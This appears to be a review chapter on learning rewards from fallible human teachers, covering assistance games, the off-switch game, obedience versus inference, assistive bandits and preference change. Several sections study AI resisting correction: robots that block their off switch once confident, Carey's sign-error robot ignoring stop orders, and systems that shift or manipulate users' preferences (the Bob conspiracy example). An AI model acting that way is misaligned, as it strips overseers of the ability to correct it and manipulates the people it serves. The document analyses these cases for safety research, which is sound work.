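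The mug example shows how this can happen. Suppose a teacher's reward function consists only of the additions from that example: 900 for moving the mug to the shelf, −100 for each further step it stays there, and −1,000 for moving it back. The table shows the return for this teacher, whose discount factor is 0.91, and for someone with exactly the opposite rewards and a discount factor of 0.89.

| What happens to the mug | Teacher, discount factor 0.91 | Opposite rewards, discount factor 0.89 |
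|---|---|---|
| Stays on the desk | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to the shelf and straight back | 900 − 910 = −10 | −900 + 890 = −10 |
| Goes to the shelf for good | 900 − 1,011 = −111 | −900 + 809 = −91 |

Both people would leave the mug on the desk. A system that watches the teacher but assumes a discount factor of 0.89 could therefore infer the opposite of what the teacher wants.

Few people have a reward function like this, in which large rewards and penalties almost cancel out. The theorems show what could go wrong when a system considers every possible reward function, but not how often it goes wrong. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the system had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, which left little room for such confusions. Skalse and Abate agree that narrowing the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of the problems, provided that the true one remains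 in the set. Narrowing it this way is realistic for landing a spacecraft or tidying a desk, but much harder for everything a person cares about. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate these errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### Learning from less reliable teachers

One kind of error in the model is harmless. If people's mistakes really are random in the way the model assumes, a system that misjudges how often they make them will still rank all policies correctly. The usual model expresses a teacher's reliability as a number β:

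P(A ≻ B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B))]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with an added parameter, β. When β is 0, the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows, the teacher picks the better option more consistently.

A teacher with a lower β can be more informative. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023, revised 2026) describes a system that recommends conferences to a student and can ask professors which kinds of papers are more relevant. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, and the other has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers. Benchmark papers are worth 5 to the student and theory papers 1. If application papers are worth 8, the first conference is better, with an average value per paper of 6.6 against 5.6. If they are worth 6, the second is better, with 5.2 against 5.0.

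A professor who never makes mistakes will prefer application papers to benchmark papers whether application papers are worth 8 or 6, so the answer doesn't help the system distinguish the two cases. A professor with a β of 1 makes some mistakes, and will choose application papers about 95% of the time if they are worth 8 and 73% of the time if they are worth 6. After enough questions, the system can use this difference to tell which conference to recommend.

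In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), Barnett, Freedman and colleagues found that reliable teachers are more useful at first, when the system doesn't know which option is better. Less reliable teachers become more useful once the system knows which is better and needs to learn by how much. In a simulation with 21 teachers and 100 questions about restaurants, a system that chose its teachers this way learned more accurately than one that always asked the most reliable teacher.

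The method works only if the teachers share one goal, their errors are random, and the system knows each teacher's β. It would not correct a misconception that all the teachers share. If every teacher believes that window cleaner is good for laptop screens, their occasional disagreements show only how strongly they believe it.

The formula contains only the product of β and the gap in value, so the gap can't be worked out without knowing β. Suppose a teacher picks the faster of two robots 90% of the time and the neater of two robots 60% of the time. The teacher may care more about speed, or may care equally about both but find neatness harder to judge. A robot that has to trade speed against neatness needs to know which. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) states formally that when reliability varies, comparisons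 can't separate it from the reward function unless researchers fix part of the reliability scale in advance. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting β for each comparison to match the answer's likely reliability, so that judgements that probably reflect a bias count for less. This requires a person or another system to estimate which judgements those are.

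Freedman and colleagues note that developers of language models have usually treated all their raters as one teacher, even though raters and researchers in three well-known projects disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons. They cite a 2025 proof that no single β can represent a mixed group of such teachers. In their simulations, a system that could choose which professor to ask earned more reward than one that was assigned a professor at random. The system with random assignment typically failed to identify the best conference. These methods assume that each teacher's way of choosing stays the same, so they could misinterpret the choices of someone who is still finding out what they want.

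## Why would a system accept correction from a teacher who may be wrong?

A robot that recognizes that its teacher makes mistakes seems to have a reason to ignore corrections. A robot with a fixed goal has a stronger reason, because it can't reach the goal once someone has switched it off. In the words of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". One proposed solution is to leave the robot unsure of its goal and have it learn about the goal from the teacher.

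### Assistance games

An assistance game is a model in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward function:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the situation, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the machine's action, and θ is the goal, which the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. Solving the game means finding the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected return.

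If θ describes where everything on a desk belongs, an owner who puts a mug on the shelf tidies it and also gives the robot evidence about θ. The robot's reward depends on θ, not on the owner's approval, so the robot earns nothing extra for a desk that only looks tidy. As Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero*, RLHF can create an incentive to deceive the person, and this kind of reward removes it.

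The standard version assumes that the person knows the goal, and papers from 2026 still make this assumption. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the person knows the goal from the start. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the goal can change from round to round, but the person sees the current one before acting.

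A person can know the goal in this sense without being able to state it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) assume that the person "cannot simply explicate or write down her utility function correctly". Her choices only have to depend on that function.

### The value of a veto

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U. Being off is worth 0. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch it off.

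A person who judges perfectly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the three options are worth:

act = E[U]  
switch off = 0  
wait = E[max(U, 0)]

E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so waiting is never worse than the other options. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

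For example, suppose a robot plans to recycle a stack of old papers. It estimates a 60% chance that this is worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for an owner who always judges correctly has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner's veto prevents an expected loss of 4.

Now suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

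0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Waiting is worth more than acting, which is worth 2, as long as the owner's error rate e is below 0.4. An owner who is wrong 30% of the time is still worth asking, since waiting is then worth 3. In this example, the limit on e equals the chance that the robot's plan is bad. If the robot becomes 95% sure of its plan, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it should ask only an owner who errs less than 5% of the time.

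The limit also depends on the stakes. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which an AI assistant considers booking a hotel. The booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to the traveller, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable traveller first is worth 40.5. If the answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking, even though the traveller has a 10% chance of disliking the hotel. This is because a mistaken refusal loses 45 on average, while a bad booking loses only 5.

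Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a person who errs mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

gain from waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × P

S is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with U, the value of the action, and P is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the person's sensitivity to what is at stake. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. A lightning strike that cuts the power carries no information about U, so the robot gains nothing by exposing itself to one. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has no uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

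Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible, because the robot then couldn't pick out useful plans. Neth adds that the theorem assumes a robot that maximises expected utility and expects to update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. A robot designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes might prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it.

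### What the person has to judge

A teacher needs to know much less to play the off-switch game than to write a reward function. They only have to decide whether the robot's plan is better than stopping. Someone who sees a robot about to shred a birth certificate can stop it without knowing how the rest of the papers should be filed or what number to put on the loss.

However, a veto protects the owner only from plans that are worse than doing nothing. If the robot proposes a plan worth 1 when another would have been worth 10, the owner still approves it. For the veto to work, the owner also has to foresee what the plan will do, and stopping has to be safe. It may not be safe if the robot is carrying a full coffee pot.

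If the machine has information that a person lacks, even a perfectly rational person may be the wrong one to make the decision. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that has code for deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

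| Computer | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with the old system should refuse, because the average result of agreeing would be −1. A person with the new system should agree, because the average would be 2. This policy is worth 1 overall. The pair does better, at 1.75, if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since the worst result of running old code is −1.

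If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, it could always wait, and the result would be worth 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or letting the two communicate a limited amount, sometimes means the assistant defers less under the best policy.

### Following orders or following inferred preferences

A machine that receives many orders can learn from all of them, and may then have reason to disobey the latest one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when such disobedience helps. In its model, a person who knows the goal gives an order in each round but sometimes orders a worse action by mistake. One robot always obeys. Another uses the orders so far to estimate how much the person cares about each feature of an action, then takes the best action by that estimate.

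They proved that, with a correct model of the person, the best inferring robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that the two do equally well only if the person never makes mistakes. Single mistaken orders matter less as evidence accumulates. If an owner has sent the robot around the laptop 19 times and then orders it straight across once, the last order was probably a slip. In simulations, the inferring robot disobeyed more as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were actually best. Its advantage over the obedient robot was eventually larger with people who made more mistakes, but it took longer to learn from them.

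A wrong model of the person can reverse this result. Suppose the robot's model includes speed and neatness but not the risk to the laptop. The robot then treats an order to take the longer route as a mistake, because that route is slower and no neater. Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore err toward including too many features.

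The researchers also proposed a way to check the robot's model. Their robot chose the estimate that made the person's orders most probable, and such a robot should almost always agree with the first order it receives. It can therefore obey for a trial period and record whether it would have followed each order if that order had come first. If it would often have refused, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. A trial period of ten orders improved the results when features were missing and did no harm in the long run when none were. But the model could pass the check if the person's orders all reflect the same misconception.

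A programming error can be worse than a missing feature. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example using cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The person knows which value is correct. In one robot in ten, a wrong sign turns the −50 into 54. That robot takes the risky action even when ordered to stop, because no order can make it rate the action as bad. The person therefore loses 50 points in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 points, which is more than they could gain in the other cases.

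Carey compares this with a robot whose code makes it stop on command, whatever it calculates. The person can then order the safe action and stop any robot that does something else, which earns an average of 0.9 points. The losses return if a faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the command takes effect.

### Fully updated deference

According to the off-switch argument, a machine has a reason to defer to a person while it still has something to learn from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) object that this reason disappears once the machine has learned all it can. They call this the problem of fully updated deference.

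In the example with the stack of papers, a robot that has watched its owner until it is 99% sure of its plan should ask only if the owner errs less than 1% of the time. This is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified, but the objection concerns a robot that is very confident and wrong.

Suppose a robot considers three possible goals, which are filing papers by date, by project or by size. The owner wants some papers left where they are, which is not one of the three. When the owner reaches for the off switch, the robot concludes that it has chosen the wrong filing system. It could let itself be switched off, or it could block the switch, find out which system the owner prefers, and then file everything. The second option scores higher on every goal it considers possible. A robot that can foresee this has a reason to protect itself before it has finished learning. *CHAI, Assistance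 Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) makes the same point with a machine that is determined to make paperclips in people's favourite colour. It learns the colour and ignores every other objection.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted part of this problem. In their game, the robot can learn about the goal only from the person's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide what to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends both on what other information is available and on how well the machine's confidence matches its accuracy.

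Russell, whose research centre, CHAI, developed much of the theory of assistance games, replies that the objection assumes its conclusion. He argues that a machine can be certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave the true goal a probability of zero. A machine that starts with a broad range of possible goals would gradually converge on the right one, acting cautiously and asking permission until then. Even if that range left out the true goal, a close substitute might give people 99.9% of the benefit, probably far more than they could achieve on their own.

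Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops asking when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He also doubts that anyone can state a learning rule whose final estimate would be close to what people want. If someone found such a rule, the machine would act well but still wouldn't let people switch it off or correct an error in the rule.

The dispute depends on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of people that no further evidence would correct. For ambitious value learning, Mindermann and Armstrong's impossibility result supports Yudkowsky, because more observation does not help a machine that misunderstands how people's choices relate to their goals. A small error in that understanding also does not guarantee a small loss, as Russell's 99.9% figure would require. Russell's reply is more convincing for a task like filing papers, because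 designers can have the machine consider many more possible goals, including leaving things alone. A machine that has learned its owner's goal does no harm by overruling a mistaken veto, but an owner who can't tell whether it has learned the goal still needs a working switch.

Some researchers therefore look for reasons to accept correction that don't depend on the machine's uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to a machine already trying to maximise a person's utility, and offers a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts updates to it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of built-in reward functions can guarantee that the machine accepts correction in an adapted version of the off-switch game with private information.

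### A building assistant that learns from corrections

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in toy worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger assistance game in a version of Minecraft, where players build with blocks. The person has a particular house in mind, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

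A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on it. A neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each position and predicts what the person will do next. A search algorithm uses these predictions to simulate sequences of actions and pick a good one.

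Training also required a model of the person. The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, trained a network to imitate them, and combined it with a planning algorithm. When working with this simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of each house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with its help than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human player.

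The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. This is how correction should work in an assistance game, where one action is evidence about the whole goal. However, the assistant had no off switch, and the people knew exactly what they wanted. Those in the recordings saw the finished house as a transparent overlay, and participants in the final test built the same house five times, using the first attempt to get used to it. The researchers could calculate the reward during training because they had the plans.

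### Guarantees from 2026

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac examine how a robot's prior beliefs can leave a person unable to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The finished shape could have both new blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. The person wants both at the side, but the robot gives that shape a probability of only 20%.

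Suppose the person puts a block at the side, and the robot assumes the person is just building. The robot reasons that this is the only correct move for the first shape and one of two equally good moves for the second. It raises the probability of the first shape from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, and puts its own block on top. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have put its block at the side. Either way, they end up with the second shape. This happens whenever the robot starts with a probability below one third for the first shape.

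A robot that expects to be taught instead assumes that someone who wanted the second shape would have put a block on top, because that move makes the goal obvious. It concludes that a block at the side means the first shape, however unlikely that shape seemed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result when each goal has its own signal and the teacher loses nothing by sending it. They tested the method only in calculations for block building. However, in Milli and Dragan's experiment with real people, a robot that expected teaching did no better, even when people were trying to teach.

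Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study what a pair can learn over many rounds. In each round, the person sees the current preference and acts, the assistant responds, and both see the reward. The researchers give efficient learning algorithms for both players. With these algorithms, the pair's average reward in the long run is at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The shortfall from that level roughly halves when the number of rounds increases 16-fold. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every such game, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. However, the guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, and few people would do that in an everyday task such as tidying a desk.

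### If the person does not know the goal either

Garber and colleagues proved that a machine can always defer to a rational person who has all the information it has, even if neither knows everything that matters. An owner who isn't sure whether they will need some old receipts can therefore still be the right person to decide. The arithmetic of the 6 − 10e example also holds whatever the cause of the owner's errors, as long as the machine has a good estimate of how often they occur. But if the owner is confidently wrong about a whole class of actions, such as using window cleaner on screens, the owner's veto gives no protection against them.

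The results on inference depend more on the person knowing the goal. Milli and colleagues' theorem treats every order as evidence about one fixed set of preferences, so the robot might dismiss a real change of mind as a mistake. AssistanceZero tries to infer a single fixed house plan, so someone who decided halfway through that they wanted a flat roof would be giving it evidence about two different plans. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's game, a person who doesn't yet know which shape they want has nothing to signal, but the robot would still interpret their first move as a definite answer.

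Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow preferences to change, but they fix the whole sequence of preferences before the first round. The person therefore can't discover a preference by living with an arrangement for a month, and the assistant can't influence what the person will want next. The assistive bandit model instead assumes that the person doesn't know the reward function at the start and learns the value of each option by trying it.

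## What if the teacher is still finding out what they want?

When someone is still trying out desk layouts, their requests reflect only what they have experienced so far. A system that treats those requests as settled preferences can stop them from discovering a better layout.

### Learning by trying

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) model this situation in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which a player chooses repeatedly between several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", without knowing their average payouts. The player has to balance exploring unfamiliar machines against using the one that has paid best so far. The assistive version is an assistance game in which a robot operates the machines for a person who does not know the payouts at the start. Each round has three steps:

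1. The person requests an option, based on the options and rewards they have seen so far.
2. The robot picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees what the robot picked and experiences the reward. The robot never sees the reward.

Each option has a fixed average reward, and the pair tries to keep its total regret low. The pair is "consistent" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

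The robot's job is easy if the person already knows what they want. Suppose an old desk layout gives its owner a good day 50% of the time and a new one 80% of the time, so that they are worth 0.5 and 0.8. The owner knows this and asks for the better one on 90% of days. The robot can simply set up whichever layout the owner has requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove a limit on its expected regret, which in this case is

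total regret ≤ (0.8 − 0.5) / (√0.9 − √0.1)² = 0.75

With the robot, the owner therefore loses less than one good day in total, however long it works. Someone who has to learn the values from scratch generally can't do as well, because total regret keeps growing slowly even with the best learning strategies.

### How a helpful robot can block learning

Now suppose the owner knows that the old layout is worth 0.5 but has never tried the new one. The owner asks for the new layout on the first day out of curiosity, and afterwards asks for whichever layout has the better average so far. The robot still follows the most frequent request, or the latest one if requests are tied.

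The first day goes badly, as 20% of days with the new layout do. The new layout's average is now 0, so the owner asks for the old one on day 2 and every day after that. The robot complies, so the owner never gets evidence that would change their mind. The pair loses an average of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 good days per day, or about 300 over 1,000 days. Since this happens to one owner in five, the average loss across all owners is at least 0.06 a day, and it never shrinks. Chan and colleagues prove that a pair of this kind can fail to be consistent.

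An owner without a robot could make the same mistake, but this robot makes it harder to undo. If the owner asks to try the new layout again after 40 days, the robot treats the request as an error and sets up the old one.

The robot can fix the problem by setting up the new layout now and then, regardless of what the owner requests. Suppose it does so on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and that days 2 and 4 go well. The new layout's average is then 2/3, so the owner asks for it from day 5. By day 6 the owner has requested each layout three times, and the robot switches to the new one. If the early trials had gone badly, later ones would eventually have brought the average close to 0.8. Even if the new layout were really worth only 0.2, the ten trials in the first 1,024 days would give the owner only about three fewer good days.

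Chan and colleagues prove that this approach is consistent for any number of options. For this to hold, the robot has to keep trying every option, but more and more rarely, and the person has to request the option with the best average so far more often than any other. The robot has to override some requests, which is reasonable for desk layouts but not for irreversible actions such as shredding papers.

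### Why a worse learner can be easier to help

Some people who learn badly on their own are very easy to help. Suppose an owner keeps yesterday's layout if the day went well and otherwise asks for a different one, a strategy known as win-stay-lose-shift. Alone, this owner never settles on a layout, because they abandon even the best one after a bad day. But a robot that knows about the habit can tell from each request whether the previous day was good or bad, so it has all the information the owner has and can use the best strategy known for exploring. Chan and colleagues prove that this pair can do as well as the best possible solo player.

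An owner who learns well but whose requests reveal little may be harder to help. If a robot chooses among N options and is wrong with a probability of at most f, the person's requests must have given it at least

(1 − f) × log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which option is best. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) For 1,024 options and an error rate of 10%, that is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 bits.

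### Experiments with simulated people

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated people who had four options and 50 rounds. Each option had a fixed probability of giving a reward of 1 rather than 0. The researchers trained a neural network to act as the robot for each of five learning strategies. They trained another robot for a person who already knew the best option, requested it 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random. They then paired that robot with the learners. The table shows how much each robot changed the total reward, compared with the person acting alone.

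| How the person learns | Robot with the right model | Robot that assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the best option so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Requests each option as often as it seems likely to be the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gives extra credit to uncertain options, with some noise (UCL) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
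| Near-optimal exploration (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the right model, the robot helped all four of the weaker learners. Assisted win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. The robot slightly harmed the near-optimal learner because its training was imperfect, and it would have done better to obey every request. When the robot wrongly assumed that the person already knew the rewards, the result was worse than no help in every case except UCL.

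Assuming the wrong kind of learner could also do harm. For example, people who usually requested the best option so far but sometimes chose at random lost reward with every robot except the one trained for them.

In another version, the robot could choose an option itself or let the person choose. The trained robot first tried all the options evenly to give the person experience, then let the person choose while it watched, and finally chose the option that seemed best. A robot that assumed the person already knew the rewards skipped the first stage.

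Lawrence Chan, the first author, later criticised the paper for using a setting that may be too simple to be interesting. Chan saw its main contribution as showing that ignoring a person's learning can do lasting harm. The paper did not show how to build learning into a practical algorithm, because the researchers left that to a neural network trained on simulated people. Chan thought that even a simple test with real people would have made the paper much stronger.

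*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* extends the theory to tasks in which actions change the situation, but its system only watches the person and can't try options for them. The system can work out how the person values the options they like less if the person keeps choosing those options occasionally, following the Bradley-Terry model. By the paper's own account, this model does not capture the limits of human reasoning.

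### Preferences that form when someone asks

In the bandit model, each layout's value is fixed from the start, and the owner only has to discover it. Many psychologists doubt that all preferences are like this. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, present evidence that people often construct their preferences when asked about them, using whatever cues are available. In the best-known experiments, people tend to choose a bet that will probably win a small sum over a long shot at a large one, but put a higher price on the long shot. Their choices and prices would agree if both came from one stored ranking.

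A teacher who constructs preferences is harder to learn from than one who makes random errors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares constructing a preference to drawing from a collection of considerations, where the situation determines which ones come to mind. An owner who has just lost a receipt may judge two desks by how easy it is to find things, then judge the same desks the next day by how calm they look. Averaging the two answers only reflects how often the researcher happened to ask in each situation, and there may have been no original preference to recover.

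*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing only the wording of the question can meaningfully shift people's comparisons, though the effect depends on the task. It recommends training people and wording questions so that the answers fit the learning algorithm's assumptions. This can make the learned reward function more accurate if the researchers know what the person is trying to achieve. If the person has not decided yet, the training and wording partly determine what they decide.

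People may not notice when someone swaps the answer they chose for the one they rejected. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One person chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" after the swap, although it contained errors.

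The experiment shows that people can easily justify a preference they never expressed, but it does not show that their first choice was arbitrary. They saw only one answer when they wrote their explanation and had little reason to suspect a trick. Some explanations fitted the original choice better than the swapped one. Still, developers would find such errors hard to spot. When Wu reversed 10% of the choices in a training set, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

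Other evidence suggests that broad preferences are more stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up with people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI systems to behave. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32% by 2025, yet 92% agreed that their old description still reflected their preferences. The 92% figure may overstate stability, because it is easier to agree with one's own earlier words than to write the same thing again. People could also have stable views about honesty or politeness and still waver between two particular answers.

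*Values and preferences*, a review of this research, argues that the dispute depends partly on what "constructed" means. If it only means that preferences change with context, then all preferences are constructed, because context affects nearly every part of a judgement. An owner could still reliably want a clear desk for work and not mind a messy one on holiday, and a system could learn that preference by taking the context into account.

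### Criteria that change during grading

Teachers also change their standards as they see more of a system's work. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software professionals grade a language model's attempts to list the people, companies and other things named in tweets. They used a tool that turned their criteria into automatic checks and compared those checks' results with their own grades.

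Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants initially failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another wasn't sure whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike", and said "it's hard to know until you see it". Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade answers, but they can't work out those criteria without grading some.

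The hashtag question is like trying a new desk layout, because the participant had not considered the case before. The change from "all" to "most" is more troubling. The participants may have realised their first rule was too strict, or lowered their standards to fit what the model could do.

Early grades can be misleading because they reflect a standard the teacher no longer holds. Trying to be consistent can make this worse. One participant twice reported giving a bad grade to an answer they did not think was bad, just to match their earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues suggest that tools should let people revise their criteria and grades together. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a tool that does not require criteria in advance. It helps people develop scoring rules by examining what answers with the same score have in common and how they differ from the others.

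People's criteria might eventually stop changing if they graded more answers, and a short study of nine people can't rule this out. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they would, because the criteria depended on the answers people saw. A new version of the model may produce new kinds of answers, which could change the criteria again.

### When the system changes what its teacher wants

In the grading study, people changed their minds because of what the model happened to produce. Conversation with a model can influence people more directly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 US adults thought through a decision, some of them with the help of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Those who talked to a chatbot gave more priority to personal concerns than those who received AI material without interaction, although nobody had told the chatbots to discuss values. The shift had faded by the next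 task, but it still matters if the person makes the decision while it lasts.

Some changes in what people want last longer. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute conversation, 70% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The effect held whichever partner people had originally wanted.

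The researchers then worked with OpenAI on a 28-day trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 32% to 43%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 83% to 72%. Among those assigned impersonal topics, both figures barely changed.

Much of this could be ordinary learning. People who first wanted a human came to think more highly of the chatbot's emotional support after experiencing it, just as an owner might come to like a desk layout after a week. But people whose chatbot expressed more affection, or validated their feelings more often, were also more likely to prefer AI at the end. This is only a correlation, and the study measured stated preferences, not whom people later turned to, but it suggests that a system could earn approval by making people want what it offers.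 As Kanwal and Tran point out, a measure based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish changing what people want from serving them well.

### Which preferences should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might also learn to soothe her worries about her health, since that is easier than getting her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but her earlier self might be horrified.

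Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which they write as θ:

R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the situation, a is the system's action and s′ is the situation that follows. θ covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it. The same person can therefore score the same event differently at different times.

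In their simplest example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer, who rates each further showing at +100. Doing nothing at the start is worth 0. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, n showings are worth −100 + 100 × (n − 1). Five showings are worth 300, which is more than 0, so the system converts him.

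Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose ratings count. The table shows how each rule would affect Bob, who is not a believer at the start.

| Whose ratings count | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | The system converts him if it has more than two steps | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Bob at the end | The system converts him, even with one step | Ignores all earlier objections |
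| Bob at the start | Nothing | Prevents him from changing his mind later |
| Bob as he would have developed without the system | Nothing | Gives up on helping him improve beyond that |
| Bob at each moment, with any influence forbidden | Nothing | May leave the system almost nothing useful to do |
| Bob now, looking one step ahead | Nothing | Limits what the system can do, and can still favour clickbait |
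| One version of Bob that somebody selects | Depends on the version | Somebody has to justify the selection |
| Every possible Bob, each of whom must do at least as well as with no system | Nothing | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommendation systems to maximise clicks over time resembles the first rule. They compare the usual form of RLHF for language models to the second rule, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

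Initial preferences don't always work as the target, even though Bob's seem the obvious choice in this story. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would hate it once he started. If Bob had already been a believer when training began, a system that served his initial preferences would also work to keep him one.

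We can't tell from Bob's ratings alone whose preferences should count. The same ratings could describe someone who hates piano lessons at first and later loves playing, and many people would then side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct rule, but they note that people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

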